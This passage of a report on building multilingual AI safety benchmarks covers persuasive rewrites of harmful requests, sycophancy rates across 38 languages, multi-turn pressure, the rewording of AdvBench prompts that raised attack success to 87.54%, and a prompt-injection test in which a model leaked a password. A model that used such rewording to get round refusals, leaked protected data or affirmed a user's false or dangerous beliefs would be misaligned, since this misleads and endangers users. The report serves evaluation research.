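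Training does seem able to reduce the weakness to persuasion. Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 requests, half of them harmless. The retrained model fulfilled 15.7% of persuasive requests and 19.0% of base ones. They acknowledge that they still need a separate test of over-refusal, so the model may simply have become more reluctant to help people who explain themselves.

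### Keeping the request the same

The main difficulty in writing persuasive versions is that the new request may ask for less than the original, or for something legitimate. For example, a seed request might ask for a bread recipe with exact quantities and baking times. A writer adds an argument about the value of home baking and ends by asking the model to explain why people bake their own bread. The new request is still about bread, but a good answer to it would not contain a recipe.

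If the seed request had been harmful, a helpful answer to the new question might not be a safety failure. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they labelled answers by hand. Some answers to persuasive versions contained a bulleted list that looked like compliance but did not help with the original request.

The effect on the score depends on which request the judge sees. Suppose a builder tests 300 seed requests, and the model gives harmful answers to 45 of the plain versions, or 15%. Rewriting the requests persuasively turns 90 of them into legitimate questions. The model helps with 75 of those 90 and gives harmful answers to 30 of the 210 that kept their meaning.

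- **The judge sees the persuasive version:** it may count all 105 helpful answers as failures, for an ASR of 35%.
- **The judge sees the seed request:** it counts only the 30 harmful answers, for an ASR of 10%.
- **The builder removes the drifted versions first:** the ASR is 30 out of 210, or about 14%.

The same prompts could thus suggest that persuasion makes the model much more dangerous or somewhat safer. If the plain versions of the remaining 210 requests also have an ASR of about 14%, persuasion had no overall effect.

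Scoring against the seed request, as SORRY-Bench does, avoids penalizing a model for answering a persuasive version that has drifted into a legitimate question. The builder still has to find these versions and rewrite or remove them before testing any model, because later decisions could depend on how the models answered. If the builder removes a persuasive version, they must also remove its plain counterpart from the comparison.

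Three checks catch different kinds of drift:

| Check | What the reviewer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | Lists what a complete answer to each version would contain and compares the lists | A change in depth, if both versions cover the same points |
| Same level of detail | Marks whether each version asks for a general explanation, a set of steps or exact specifications | Detail that a version implies without stating |
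| Blind human review | Restates what the message asks for and says whether a model should decline, without seeing the seed request or the technique's name | Drift that a convincing argument conceals from the reviewer as well |

Blind review matters because a reviewer who knows that a prompt is a "persuasive version" of a harmful request will tend to assume it is still harmful. Mixing in plain requests and honest questions makes the technique harder to guess, but reviewers can usually still recognise an appeal to authority from the text. Specialised subjects also need specialist reviewers, because others may not know enough to notice that a small change has made a technical request harmless.

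Software can help with the narrower question of how much the phrasing changed. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of manipulation in relationships through chat, pairs direct prompts with indirect paraphrases that keep the same role, category, difficulty and expected outcome. In a word count, markers of direct intent fell from 1.27 in the direct prompts to 0.67 in the paraphrases, and markers of indirectness rose from 0.38 to 1.51.

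These counts show that the wording became less direct, but not that the request stayed the same. In one published pair, the direct prompt mentions money, while the paraphrase mentions only something "material". Both prompts have the same labels, so a check of the labels would miss this loss of detail, but a reviewer comparing how specific the prompts are should catch it.

With 300 seed requests, six techniques and four languages, there are 7,200 persuasive versions, and reviewing each one for two minutes takes 240 hours. A builder who doesn't have that much time can check a random sample for each technique and language. If none of 60 sampled versions has drifted, the true rate of drift is probably below 5%, by the same calculation as for a sample with no harmful answers. Versions that add a claimed purpose may need more checking than the rest, because the purpose can change the correct answer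 even when the information sought is identical. Some purposes warrant only a general explanation.

### Users who press a belief

Some users don't ask for forbidden content but want the model to agree with them. For example, a man may say that he now eats only meat and ask the model to confirm that plants are toxic. If the model agrees, a benchmark that counts harmful help could miss the failure, because the response contains no harmful instructions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to affirm a user's opinion regardless of the facts.

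Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They wrote 150 prompts for each of 33 topics: 17 neutral topics such as diet, 12 controversial ones such as immigration, and 4 safety-critical ones such as drug use. They used translation software to produce the versions in other languages, giving 4,950 prompts per language. They tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

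The models did not write any answers. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed, declined or stayed neutral. The team calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, using the average log-probability of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

S(reply) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the reply. Dividing by N keeps a longer reply from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher score. This method avoids judging garbled text in languages that a model writes badly.

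The team sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and 5 "zero-shot" languages. The last group (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) is almost absent from the data that teaches models to follow instructions. These are the sycophancy rates, in percent:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
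| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

All six models had their highest rates in the zero-shot languages. The pattern for low-resource languages is less uniform than Shah and colleagues suggest in calling the effect universal. Gemma's rate barely rose, and Sarvam-M's fell by a point. Sarvam-M specialises in Indian languages, and most of the 14 low-resource languages are spoken in India.

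Much of the rise in these rates could come from models losing the ability to tell the replies apart, rather than from agreeing with users more. Averaged over the six models, the rate goes from 27% in high-resource languages to 37% in low-resource and 48% in zero-shot ones. A model that understood nothing would pick each reply about half the time, if the two were otherwise equally likely, so the zero-shot rate is close to guessing.

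Several models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so guessing can't explain all the results. Those models may favour agreement itself. They may also favour replies that repeat the user's own words, because a language model can assign a higher probability to repeated words whatever the opinion. Scoring the same two replies after a neutral question would help separate these explanations, just as a plain request provides a baseline for its persuasive version.

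Shah and colleagues also conclude that safety-critical topics receive no extra protection in zero-shot languages, because the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages is about the same for every kind of topic. Qwen's gap, for example, is 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. But a model with similar gaps could still agree with dangerous beliefs much less often than with harmless ones in both groups of languages. Anyone repeating the study should publish the rates for each kind of topic as well as the gaps.

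Two bilingual volunteers per language rated the translations and agreed about 90% of the time. That figure does not measure how many translations were good. The study also gives each model one prompt and two fixed replies, so it cannot show what happens when a user keeps pressing the model. Shah and colleagues expect sycophancy to be higher in such conversations but did not test this.

### Repeated pressure

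Most of the results so far come from single messages. In a conversation, a person who gets a refusal can object, give another reason or ask again, and the model's next answer takes the earlier messages into account. Some techniques depend on that history. For example, a single message can claim that the model helped earlier, but testing how a model responds after it has actually helped requires a conversation.

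Giarrusso and colleagues collected conversations of this kind by giving 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to try to make Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, break its rules. This produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of 2.95 adversarial messages each. The team labelled the techniques in every conversation by hand.

Giarrusso and colleagues point out that a harmful aim can emerge gradually, through messages that each look harmless. A judge or filter that reads one message at a time has little to detect. The model's replies may also seem acceptable individually but together provide the harmful help. The judge should therefore read the whole conversation.

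The collection is better suited to studying how people apply pressure than to measuring how well a technique works. The students chose their own approaches, often combined several, and talked to only one model. If a technique appears in many successful conversations, it may be effective, or the more skilled students may have preferred it.

Results from single messages are not enough to calculate the success rate over a conversation. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, but in a conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A previous refusal might make the model more likely to refuse again, or the user's persistence might make it more likely to comply, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the formula predicts.

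A builder can measure this with three conditions that use the same seed requests:

1. Send the plain request three times, in separate conversations.
2. Send the plain request three times in one conversation.
3. Send the plain request once, followed by two persuasive messages in the same conversation.

Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the conversation's history, and comparing the last two shows what persuasion adds to repetition. For each condition, the builder should report the share of requests that have produced harmful help by the end of each turn, because a single final figure doesn't show whether the model failed immediately or only under pressure.

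Fixed follow-up messages keep the test identical for every model, but they may not fit the model's last reply. A human tester can respond naturally, but then each model gets a different test. One compromise is to write a few follow-ups in advance for the likely kinds of reply, such as a refusal, a partial answer or a misunderstanding.

The last of these matters most in languages that a model handles badly. A Somali speaker may repeat a harmless question and explain why she is asking only because the first answer missed the point. The test should include conversations like hers too, because a model that treats persistence as a sign of bad intent would refuse her.

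## Checking prompts against how people write

A test prompt is realistic if the kind of user it represents would plausibly send it. Researchers call this ecological validity, the degree to which a test resembles the conditions it is meant to represent. Few benchmark builders have much evidence that their prompts are realistic, because most write the prompts themselves, generate them with a language model, or take them from older benchmarks.

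*SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, documents these habits. It covers 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, 113 of them English-only. Of the 144, 70 were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text from language models. Of the 59 released in 2024, 34 reused older data in whole or in part. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and chatbots.

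The review found only one dataset devoted to each of Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Later benchmarks such as IndoSafety and XL-SafetyBench added more languages but did less to make prompts sound natural, since language models drafted many of them.

### Realistic for whom

Röttger and colleagues ask builders to state which users a benchmark represents, and give vulnerable, malicious and adversarial users as examples. The evidence that a builder needs depends on the answer:

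| User | Realistic wording | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attacker | Anything a person would try in order to get the answer, however odd | Recorded attempts and jailbreak texts that circulate online | Careful attackers leave few public traces |
| Ordinary person with a harmful aim | What that person would type first | Conversation logs | Such requests are rare, and the aim is often unclear |
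| Person with a legitimate aim | An honest question, with as little explanation as people usually give | Conversation logs and recruited volunteers | Volunteers may write differently when a researcher sets the question |
| Vulnerable person | A message that may omit the facts that make an answer dangerous | Conversations that people agree to share | Few people share their most sensitive messages |

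A perfect log of what people type would show how they phrase questions about dangerous subjects, but often not which of them had a harmful aim, because people can ask the same question for different reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs identical questions with innocent and malicious motives. One question asks what to do about a wild animal in a suburb, and the malicious sender plans to provoke or capture the animal for amusement.

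For vulnerable users, the information a prompt leaves out matters as much as its wording. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a test in which an LLM judge rates an answer's safety for a generic user, and then for a particular user whose circumstances it is given. Putting those circumstances into every prompt would make a benchmark easier to judge, but unrealistic if people in that situation seldom mention them.

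### The audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench has 520 harmful requests and HarmBench's standard set has 200. Many later benchmarks borrow from them, so any fault in their wording spreads. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined how well the two sets represent real attacks.

Golchin and Wetter first listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two sets combined. Many name a crime, and others, such as "without getting caught", reveal bad intent. They consider this unrealistic because even an unskilled attacker would avoid incriminating language. The lists show that overt phrases are common in the two sets, but not how many prompts contain one or how often such phrases occur in real harmful requests.

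They also looked for duplicates. Software converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared every pair by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Two prompts score 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to at least one other, and over 11% had a match at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts matched another, compared with 3.5% in its own GSM8K sample.

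GSM8K may not be a fair comparison, because its problems are short stories with different characters and objects, while AdvBench consists of one-sentence commands that often begin alike. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of shared openings, and they regard GSM8K as a lenient standard. The matches at 0.95 and 0.99 are a problem even without the comparison.

Duplicate prompts reduce a benchmark's effective size. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of matches at a similarity threshold of 0.9, 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts remained. The smaller set widens the margin of error for an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% from about 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points. A builder who translates all 520 prompts into ten languages also pays to translate the duplicates into each language.

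When Golchin and Wetter removed the overt wording from AdvBench's prompts, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that models refuse these prompts mainly because of the overt words, so the benchmarks overestimate safety. The result is good evidence that a model can refuse AdvBench's prompts and still fail on other wordings, but much weaker evidence that the new wordings resemble what people send.

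The audit describes real attacks as having three traits: a hidden aim, careful construction, and a difference from everyday prompts. This description is based on earlier literature rather than logs, including a 2002 book on deceiving people and research on fooling spam filters and image classifiers. It fits a determined attacker reasonably well. But an ordinary person with a harmful aim may simply ask, as the "naive" users in AILuminate do, so a blunt request could also be realistic. A set of prompts that perfectly matched everyday chatbot use would fail the audit's third test, difference from everyday prompts.

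The rewriting also moved some requests from the real world into a fictional one, which can change their aim. Golchin and Wetter addressed this by having an LLM judge compare each answer with the original harmful aim and rate it safer if that aim had been lost. An answer also had to be practical, meaning its details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments, and more than 98% of the unsafe answers on AdvBench met this requirement.

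Those checks address much of the objection, since the judge had access to the original aim. But the same model, GPT-5.1, rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so it could miss a change of meaning both times. Wording and setting also changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the overall rise. A third version with the original words in the new setting would help separate their effects.

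Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if developers decide that existing datasets are poor. This is a reason to repeat their work rather than dismiss it. They publish their instructions and settings, and anyone can check the duplicates in the public datasets. They also suggest that developers' internal tests share the same weakness, but this is more speculative. They infer it because those tests also rated the models as reasonably safe, and they did not examine the prompts.

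A builder can act on the duplicates immediately but needs a sample of ordinary users' prompts to decide whether the share of overt prompts is too high for those users.

### What conversation logs contain

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected real user conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. The messages are often ambiguous, and users commonly switch between languages or change the subject partway through. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn.

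Benchmark prompts vary much less in length than real users' messages. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), HarmBench's direct requests average 18 tokens, and none exceeds 39. WildChat's user messages average 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609 because a few people paste in very long texts. The median is therefore a better basis for comparison than the mean.

WildChat's users are not representative of chatbot users in general. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Zhao and colleagues expect many users to work in computing. People also shared the link on Reddit. The service required no account, which may have attracted users who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. The log therefore covers only one website's visitors in 2023 and 2024, and its content may be cruder than that of most chat logs.

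English makes up 53% of WildChat's turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of a million conversations, the English share is 78%. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once in 600 conversations from that log. Speakers of these three languages together make up an estimated 14% of internet users.

A language can have thousands of messages in a chat log but almost no harmful requests. In WildChat, the 62 languages outside the six largest listed share 14.69% of 2.64 million turns, an average of about 6,300 each. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects offensive or dangerous text, flagged 0.79% of all turns in the log for violence and far smaller shares for hate and self-harm. At those rates, an average language among the 62 would have about 49 turns flagged for violence, 9 for hate and 3 for self-harm. The tool's reported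 categories do not include fraud.

Zhao and colleagues report a much higher figure for toxic messages, with at least one of two tools flagging 10.46% of user turns. But 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. Toxic language also differs from a request for harmful help, so the tool may not flag a polite request for help with a scam.

OpenAI's tool and Detoxify often disagreed. OpenAI's flagged 6.05% of user turns, Detoxify flagged 8.12%, and only 3.73% were flagged by both. If the tools worked independently and raised no false alarms, a standard estimate of the true total would be 8.12 × 6.05 ÷ 3.73, or about 13% of turns, so together they would have missed about a fifth of that total. The real share could be larger, because both tools respond to offensive vocabulary and are likely to miss the same disguised messages.

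This matters for the dispute over AdvBench because a builder who uses such a tool to find harmful requests in a log will get a sample with too many overt ones, and people will seem to write as bluntly as the benchmark does. The builder also needs people to read a random, unfiltered sample of the log. If 1% of messages are relevant, finding 100 means reading about 10,000, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each.

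*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations, which contained 2.3 million unique prompts, and ended with 14,727 prompts about security or privacy, or 0.6% of the unique ones. Its cleaning step discarded prompts that were longer than 7,000 characters or began with known jailbreak texts. These filters suit a study of ordinary security questions, but they would remove many attackers' prompts from a safety sample.

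*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version of the newer WildChat-4.8M leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations. A builder who samples only that version will think harmful requests are even rarer than they really are.

Many jailbreak texts in WildChat are exact copies of ones that circulate online. The most common appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users. Real messages can therefore be as repetitive as AdvBench's, so duplication alone does not show that a prompt is artificial. Duplicates are still a statistical problem because they add little new information. When sampling a log, a benchmark builder should take at most one message per user and record how many copies there were. WildChat's hashed IP addresses make it possible to roughly distinguish users, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has less metadata, as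 *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out.

**Privacy.** WildChat's users had to agree twice before they could chat, the second time specifically to publication. Zhao and colleagues then used software to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details, and they list ten languages in which it worked. For smaller languages, a speaker needs to check the messages. Even without a name, an unusual story can identify its sender, especially in a small community, and the scrambled addresses could link the story to the sender's other conversations. A builder can reduce the risk by counting features of the real messages and writing new prompts with the same features, instead of copying anyone's words.

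People often disagree about which harm a conversation involves. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), two people labelled 100 conversations, half of them from public logs, and their agreement on harm categories was only 43.5%, measured as a pooled F1 score. An LLM did about as well, at 41.3%. At least two speakers should label each message in a log sample, with "unclear" as an option, and any comparison by category should include their level of agreement.

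### Other evidence of how people write

There is little evidence on how people phrase harmful requests in languages other than English. The clearest recent example is *RICoTA* (2025), a set of 609 Korean prompts built from conversations with the social chatbot Luda that users had posted on a fan forum. The conversations include attempts to break Luda's rules, simulated dating and technical tests. The wording is authentic, but users chose which conversations to post. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) makes the same point about Twitter, where users show the uses they want others to see. Forum posts are therefore useful for learning which tricks fans enjoy, but they reveal little about how somebody asks for help with fraud.

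Recruiting people gives a benchmark builder more control. The Arabic speakers who wrote *AraSafe* and the Italian students who put pressure on Minerva-7B used their own languages, but they were carrying out a task. *ChatBench* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own study, which told participants what question to answer. People who actually want an answer might behave differently, and the difference could be larger for harmful requests because a volunteer has nothing to hide.

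Many companies have transcripts of customers talking to human staff, but a benchmark that used them in place of messages to chatbots would probably be too polite. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to chatbots. The two did not differ significantly in clarity, emotional intensity or the amount of information.

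Language models exaggerate politeness when they imitate users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than real ones, and GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. The customer-service systems tested succeeded with 63.6% of real people but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. *TRACER* (2026) found that simulated users rarely make typos or leave sentences unfinished. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real behavior.

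None of these simulations involved harmful requests, so they don't show whether cleaner prompts raise or lower an ASR. They are still a reason to check any benchmark prompts written by a language model, including the persuasive versions GPT-4 wrote for SORRY-Bench.

### Natural text that nobody sent to a chatbot

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) got naturally worded prompts in a different way, by taking them from web documents. They searched over 100 million documents and built 425,000 prompts, 25,000 in each of 17 languages. An automatic tool scored every document for toxicity, which they define as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. They sampled equally from four levels of toxicity, cut each document in half, and used the first half as a prompt for the model to continue.

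Jain and colleagues found little toxic text in many languages, partly because one of the two collections they searched had already excluded pages containing words from a list of obscenities. In nine languages, including Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, fewer than 0.01% of documents were toxic. They filled the gap with about 70,000 machine-translated prompts, which make up 16.8% of the whole set. If all of them went to those nine languages, nearly a third of the prompts in each are translations. Toxicity scores before and after translation had a correlation of 0.725, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that small amounts of translated data do little harm. With that correlation, though, the original scores account for only about half of the variation in the translated scores.

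Models produced more toxic output on the benchmark than on translated WildChat messages, which makes the benchmark a harder test of toxicity but not a more realistic one. People wrote most of its text, but not as requests to a chatbot, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent how users interact with models. They also left out low-resource languages because they had no toxicity detector for them.

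*PolygloToxicityPrompts* is useful for testing whether a model will continue a hostile text in Russian. Because toxic text was easier to find in Russian than in nine other languages, the set can also supply examples of how Russian speakers insult each other, which a translator might not know. It provides little evidence of how a Russian speaker would ask for help with a crime.

### Comparing a benchmark with a log

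A builder with access to a suitable log can compare its wording with the benchmark's in seven steps:

1. **Name the user, the language and the service.** A log from a general chatbot is a poor standard for a medical one.
2. **Draw two samples.** Read one at random, and use at least two detection tools to find more harmful requests for the other. Take one message per user, and keep the two samples separate.
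3. **Have two speakers label each message.** They mark what it asks for, whether a model should decline, and whether the answer is unclear.
4. **Match the subjects.** Compare fraud with fraud, because people may phrase a question about fraud differently from one about self-harm.
5. **Count visible features.** Useful ones are median length, openly harmful words, a stated reason, politeness, typing errors and mixed languages. The people counting should not know which messages came from the log.
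6. **Report each difference with its margin of error.** Do this for every language, since the differences may not be the same.
7. **Test the whole impression.** Mix 100 prompts from the benchmark with 100 from the log and ask speakers to guess the source. Random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so a much higher score means that they can tell the two apart.

Suppose that 240 of a benchmark's 300 prompts (80%) contain openly harmful words, compared with 45 of 100 matched messages from a log (45%). The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the benchmark's prompts are clearly blunter than the logged messages.

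The builder can correct for this without discarding any prompts, by weighting the results for each style by its share of the log:

weighted ASR = Σ (share of style in the log × ASR for that style)

If the model's ASR is 5% on overt prompts and 30% on the others, the benchmark's ordinary ASR is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30%, or 10%. Weighted by the log's shares, it is 0.45 × 5% + 0.55 × 30%, or about 19%. The second figure is a better estimate for that service's users, but it relies heavily on the 60 prompts that are not overt, whose ASR has a margin of error of about 12 points. The builder should write more prompts of that kind before publishing the second figure.

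This correction would be a mistake when measuring the risk from a determined attacker, because a style that is rare in the log may be the one that works. A security benchmark should instead report the attack success rate (ASR) for each style.

Many languages have no usable log. A benchmark builder working in Somali could ask a local chatbot operator to run the first five steps on its own messages and release only the counts, which would keep the conversations private. If no operator agrees, the builder can still publish the counts for the benchmark's prompts, so that anyone who later obtains a log can compare the two.

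## Scoring answers and counting needless refusals

Once the prompts are ready, the benchmark's builder has to decide which answers count as harmful, who will judge them, and how to check that the judge is right in each language. Scoring errors can be as large as the differences between languages the benchmark is meant to measure.

National AI institutes ran into most of these problems in a joint test led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. An LLM judge scored the answers, and then speakers of each language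 scored them too. The two models are now old, since the first summary of the test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, came out in February 2025. The test still provides the most detailed public account of how human and automated scores differ between languages.

### What the rubric has to settle

A rubric is the written rule that turns an answer into a label. In a multilingual benchmark, it should ask four separate questions about each answer:

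1. Can a speaker of the language understand it, and does it address the request?
2. Does it give help that the benchmark forbids?
3. Does it decline any part of the request?
4. What language is it in?

The second and third questions need separate labels because a model can refuse and help in the same answer. In the joint test, a model answering in French declined to reveal the password, "Delta012", but then told the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as a successful defence.

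Answers that open with a warning and then give harmful help caused the most disagreement between the judge and the human annotators. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. But the guidelines also seem to have been unclear, which may explain some of the disagreement. The Cantonese annotator read them as allowing an answer that gave enabling details for a fake video of a public figure, because it included a warning. By the same guidelines, an answer that gave no harmful steps was unacceptable because it left out an ethical caution. A simpler rule is to ignore the warning and score the rest of the answer.

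The rubric also has to specify which country's law applies. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotator applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired. As a result, a prompt about "The Waste Land" that was meant to involve a copyright violation did not involve one.

Unintelligible or irrelevant answers need their own label. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise because they found that some answers were safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. If a model answers 300 requests and 30 of its answers are harmful and 120 unintelligible, its attack success rate (ASR) is 10% across all answers but about 17% across the 180 that made sense. Publishing both figures shows how much of the model's apparent safety comes from its inability to give a coherent answer.

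Models often don't reply in the language of the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. Japan's institute found that 62% of some models' answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. A score for Japanese may therefore be based on a mixture of Japanese and English answers, and the judge has to be competent in both languages.

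Some builders will want to grade how harmful an answer is instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. Korea's reviewers asked for this after four of them disagreed about several answers and one changed their mind on a second reading. Japan's team produced three levels by asking two yes-or-no questions, each marking a boundary on a single scale. Raters can probably answer these questions more consistently than they can assign a number.

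Raters in different languages may apply even a good rubric differently. In one case the English and French answers were similar, but the English annotator thought there was too little detail to act on and the French annotator did not. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the raters. Having bilingual raters score a shared set of answers before the main scoring would expose differences in how they apply the rubric.

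### Judging the original answer or a translation

An LLM judge can read an answer in its original language or in English translation. Many benchmark builders choose translation because LLM judges usually work best in English. XSafety and MultiJail both translated answers before judging them.

Translating answers into English can hide harm. Local slang for a drug may become the name of a food, a vague phrase may replace an exact quantity, or the translator may refuse to translate the worst passage. Translation can also make harmless answers look harmful. In Hindi, someone who pesters you "eats your brain", which sounds violent when translated literally. A lost negative can turn the Swahili *siwezi kukusaidia* ("I can't help you") into an offer of help, which would count as a failure under any rule based only on refusals. Translation software also tends to produce fluent sentences, so a garbled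 answer may look more useful in English than it was to the person who received it.

These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 300 requests, or 20%, in each of two languages. In the first language, translation makes 15 harmful answers look harmless and 3 harmless ones look harmful, so the measured ASR is 16%. In the second, it makes 3 harmful answers look harmless and 15 harmless ones look harmful, so the measured ASR is 24%. The benchmark would report a gap of 8 percentage points even though the model was equally safe in both languages.

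Judging an answer in its original language avoids these errors but relies on the judge's knowledge of that language. The Farsi annotator reported that the judge detected refusals only at the start of an answer, whereas Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. The judge also rejected a Farsi ballad about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English version whose hero was named Caleb. Vij and colleagues present this as possible bias. A single pair can't establish bias because both the language and the name changed, but a benchmark builder could test for it by swapping names within one language.

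Neither judging the original answers nor judging translations of them works best for every language. A builder can find out which works better by having speakers of the language label a sample of original answers, then running the judge on both versions. Vij and colleagues recommend varying the language of the judge's instructions as well.

### Where the joint test's scores diverged

Human raters judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. On privacy, English answers were acceptable less often than answers in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 points for the other.

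Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest of the five categories. For at least one model, only about half of the answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Japan's own run of the test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, compared with 33% and 23% for the other model. Korea's institute counted 127 cases in which an attack succeeded in Korean or English but not both. Of these, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English, a gap far too large to be chance.

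However, these 251 prompts tested prompt injection, in which someone writes text meant to override a chatbot operator's instructions. The testers put the operator's instructions and the user's text in a single message, so the models had no clear sign of which to obey. Products that keep the two separate may do better. Revealing a made-up password is also a different failure from helping with a crime, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle persuasive requests.

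The judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

A language's place in this list does not reliably show how well the judge handled it. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out. Cantonese had a disagreement rate of 5% or less, yet its annotator described the judge as the source of the most serious problems. For example, the judge did not flag answers that encouraged harmful ideas unless they also gave detailed steps.

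The percentages also seem to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. France's institute reports that the judge and the annotator agreed on acceptability in 97% of tasks, and disagreed on refusal in 8% of the tasks outside the jailbreak set. So the 8.3% for French probably includes many disagreements that would not change an attack success rate.

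The judge also erred in different directions across languages. It missed many Farsi refusals, but Kenya's institute reported that it counted significantly more Kiswahili answers as refusals than people did. Applying the same correction to every language would therefore make some results worse.

The same network of institutes ran a third joint test on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used two LLM judges and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on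 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were generally more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter.

Agents are harder to score than chat answers because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as a final message. The method also changed. In the earlier test, annotators could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. Seah and colleagues kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. The earlier method may therefore have suppressed some disagreement, which would explain part of the increase.

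The judges had to decide whether each task was malicious before scoring the agent's behaviour, even though the testers already knew. This sometimes caused avoidable errors, such as treating a transfer from stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute therefore wrote a version of the instructions without this question, and builders of chat benchmarks can likewise tell the judge what they already know about a request.

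### How a high agreement figure can hide a bad judge

Papers often report agreement between the judge and human raters as a single average. For example, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement of over 92% across ten languages, based on 1,280 answers, and puts the details in an appendix. An average of 92% could mean 92% in every language, or 95% in nine languages and 65% in the tenth, where the judge would disagree with the human raters about a third of the time.

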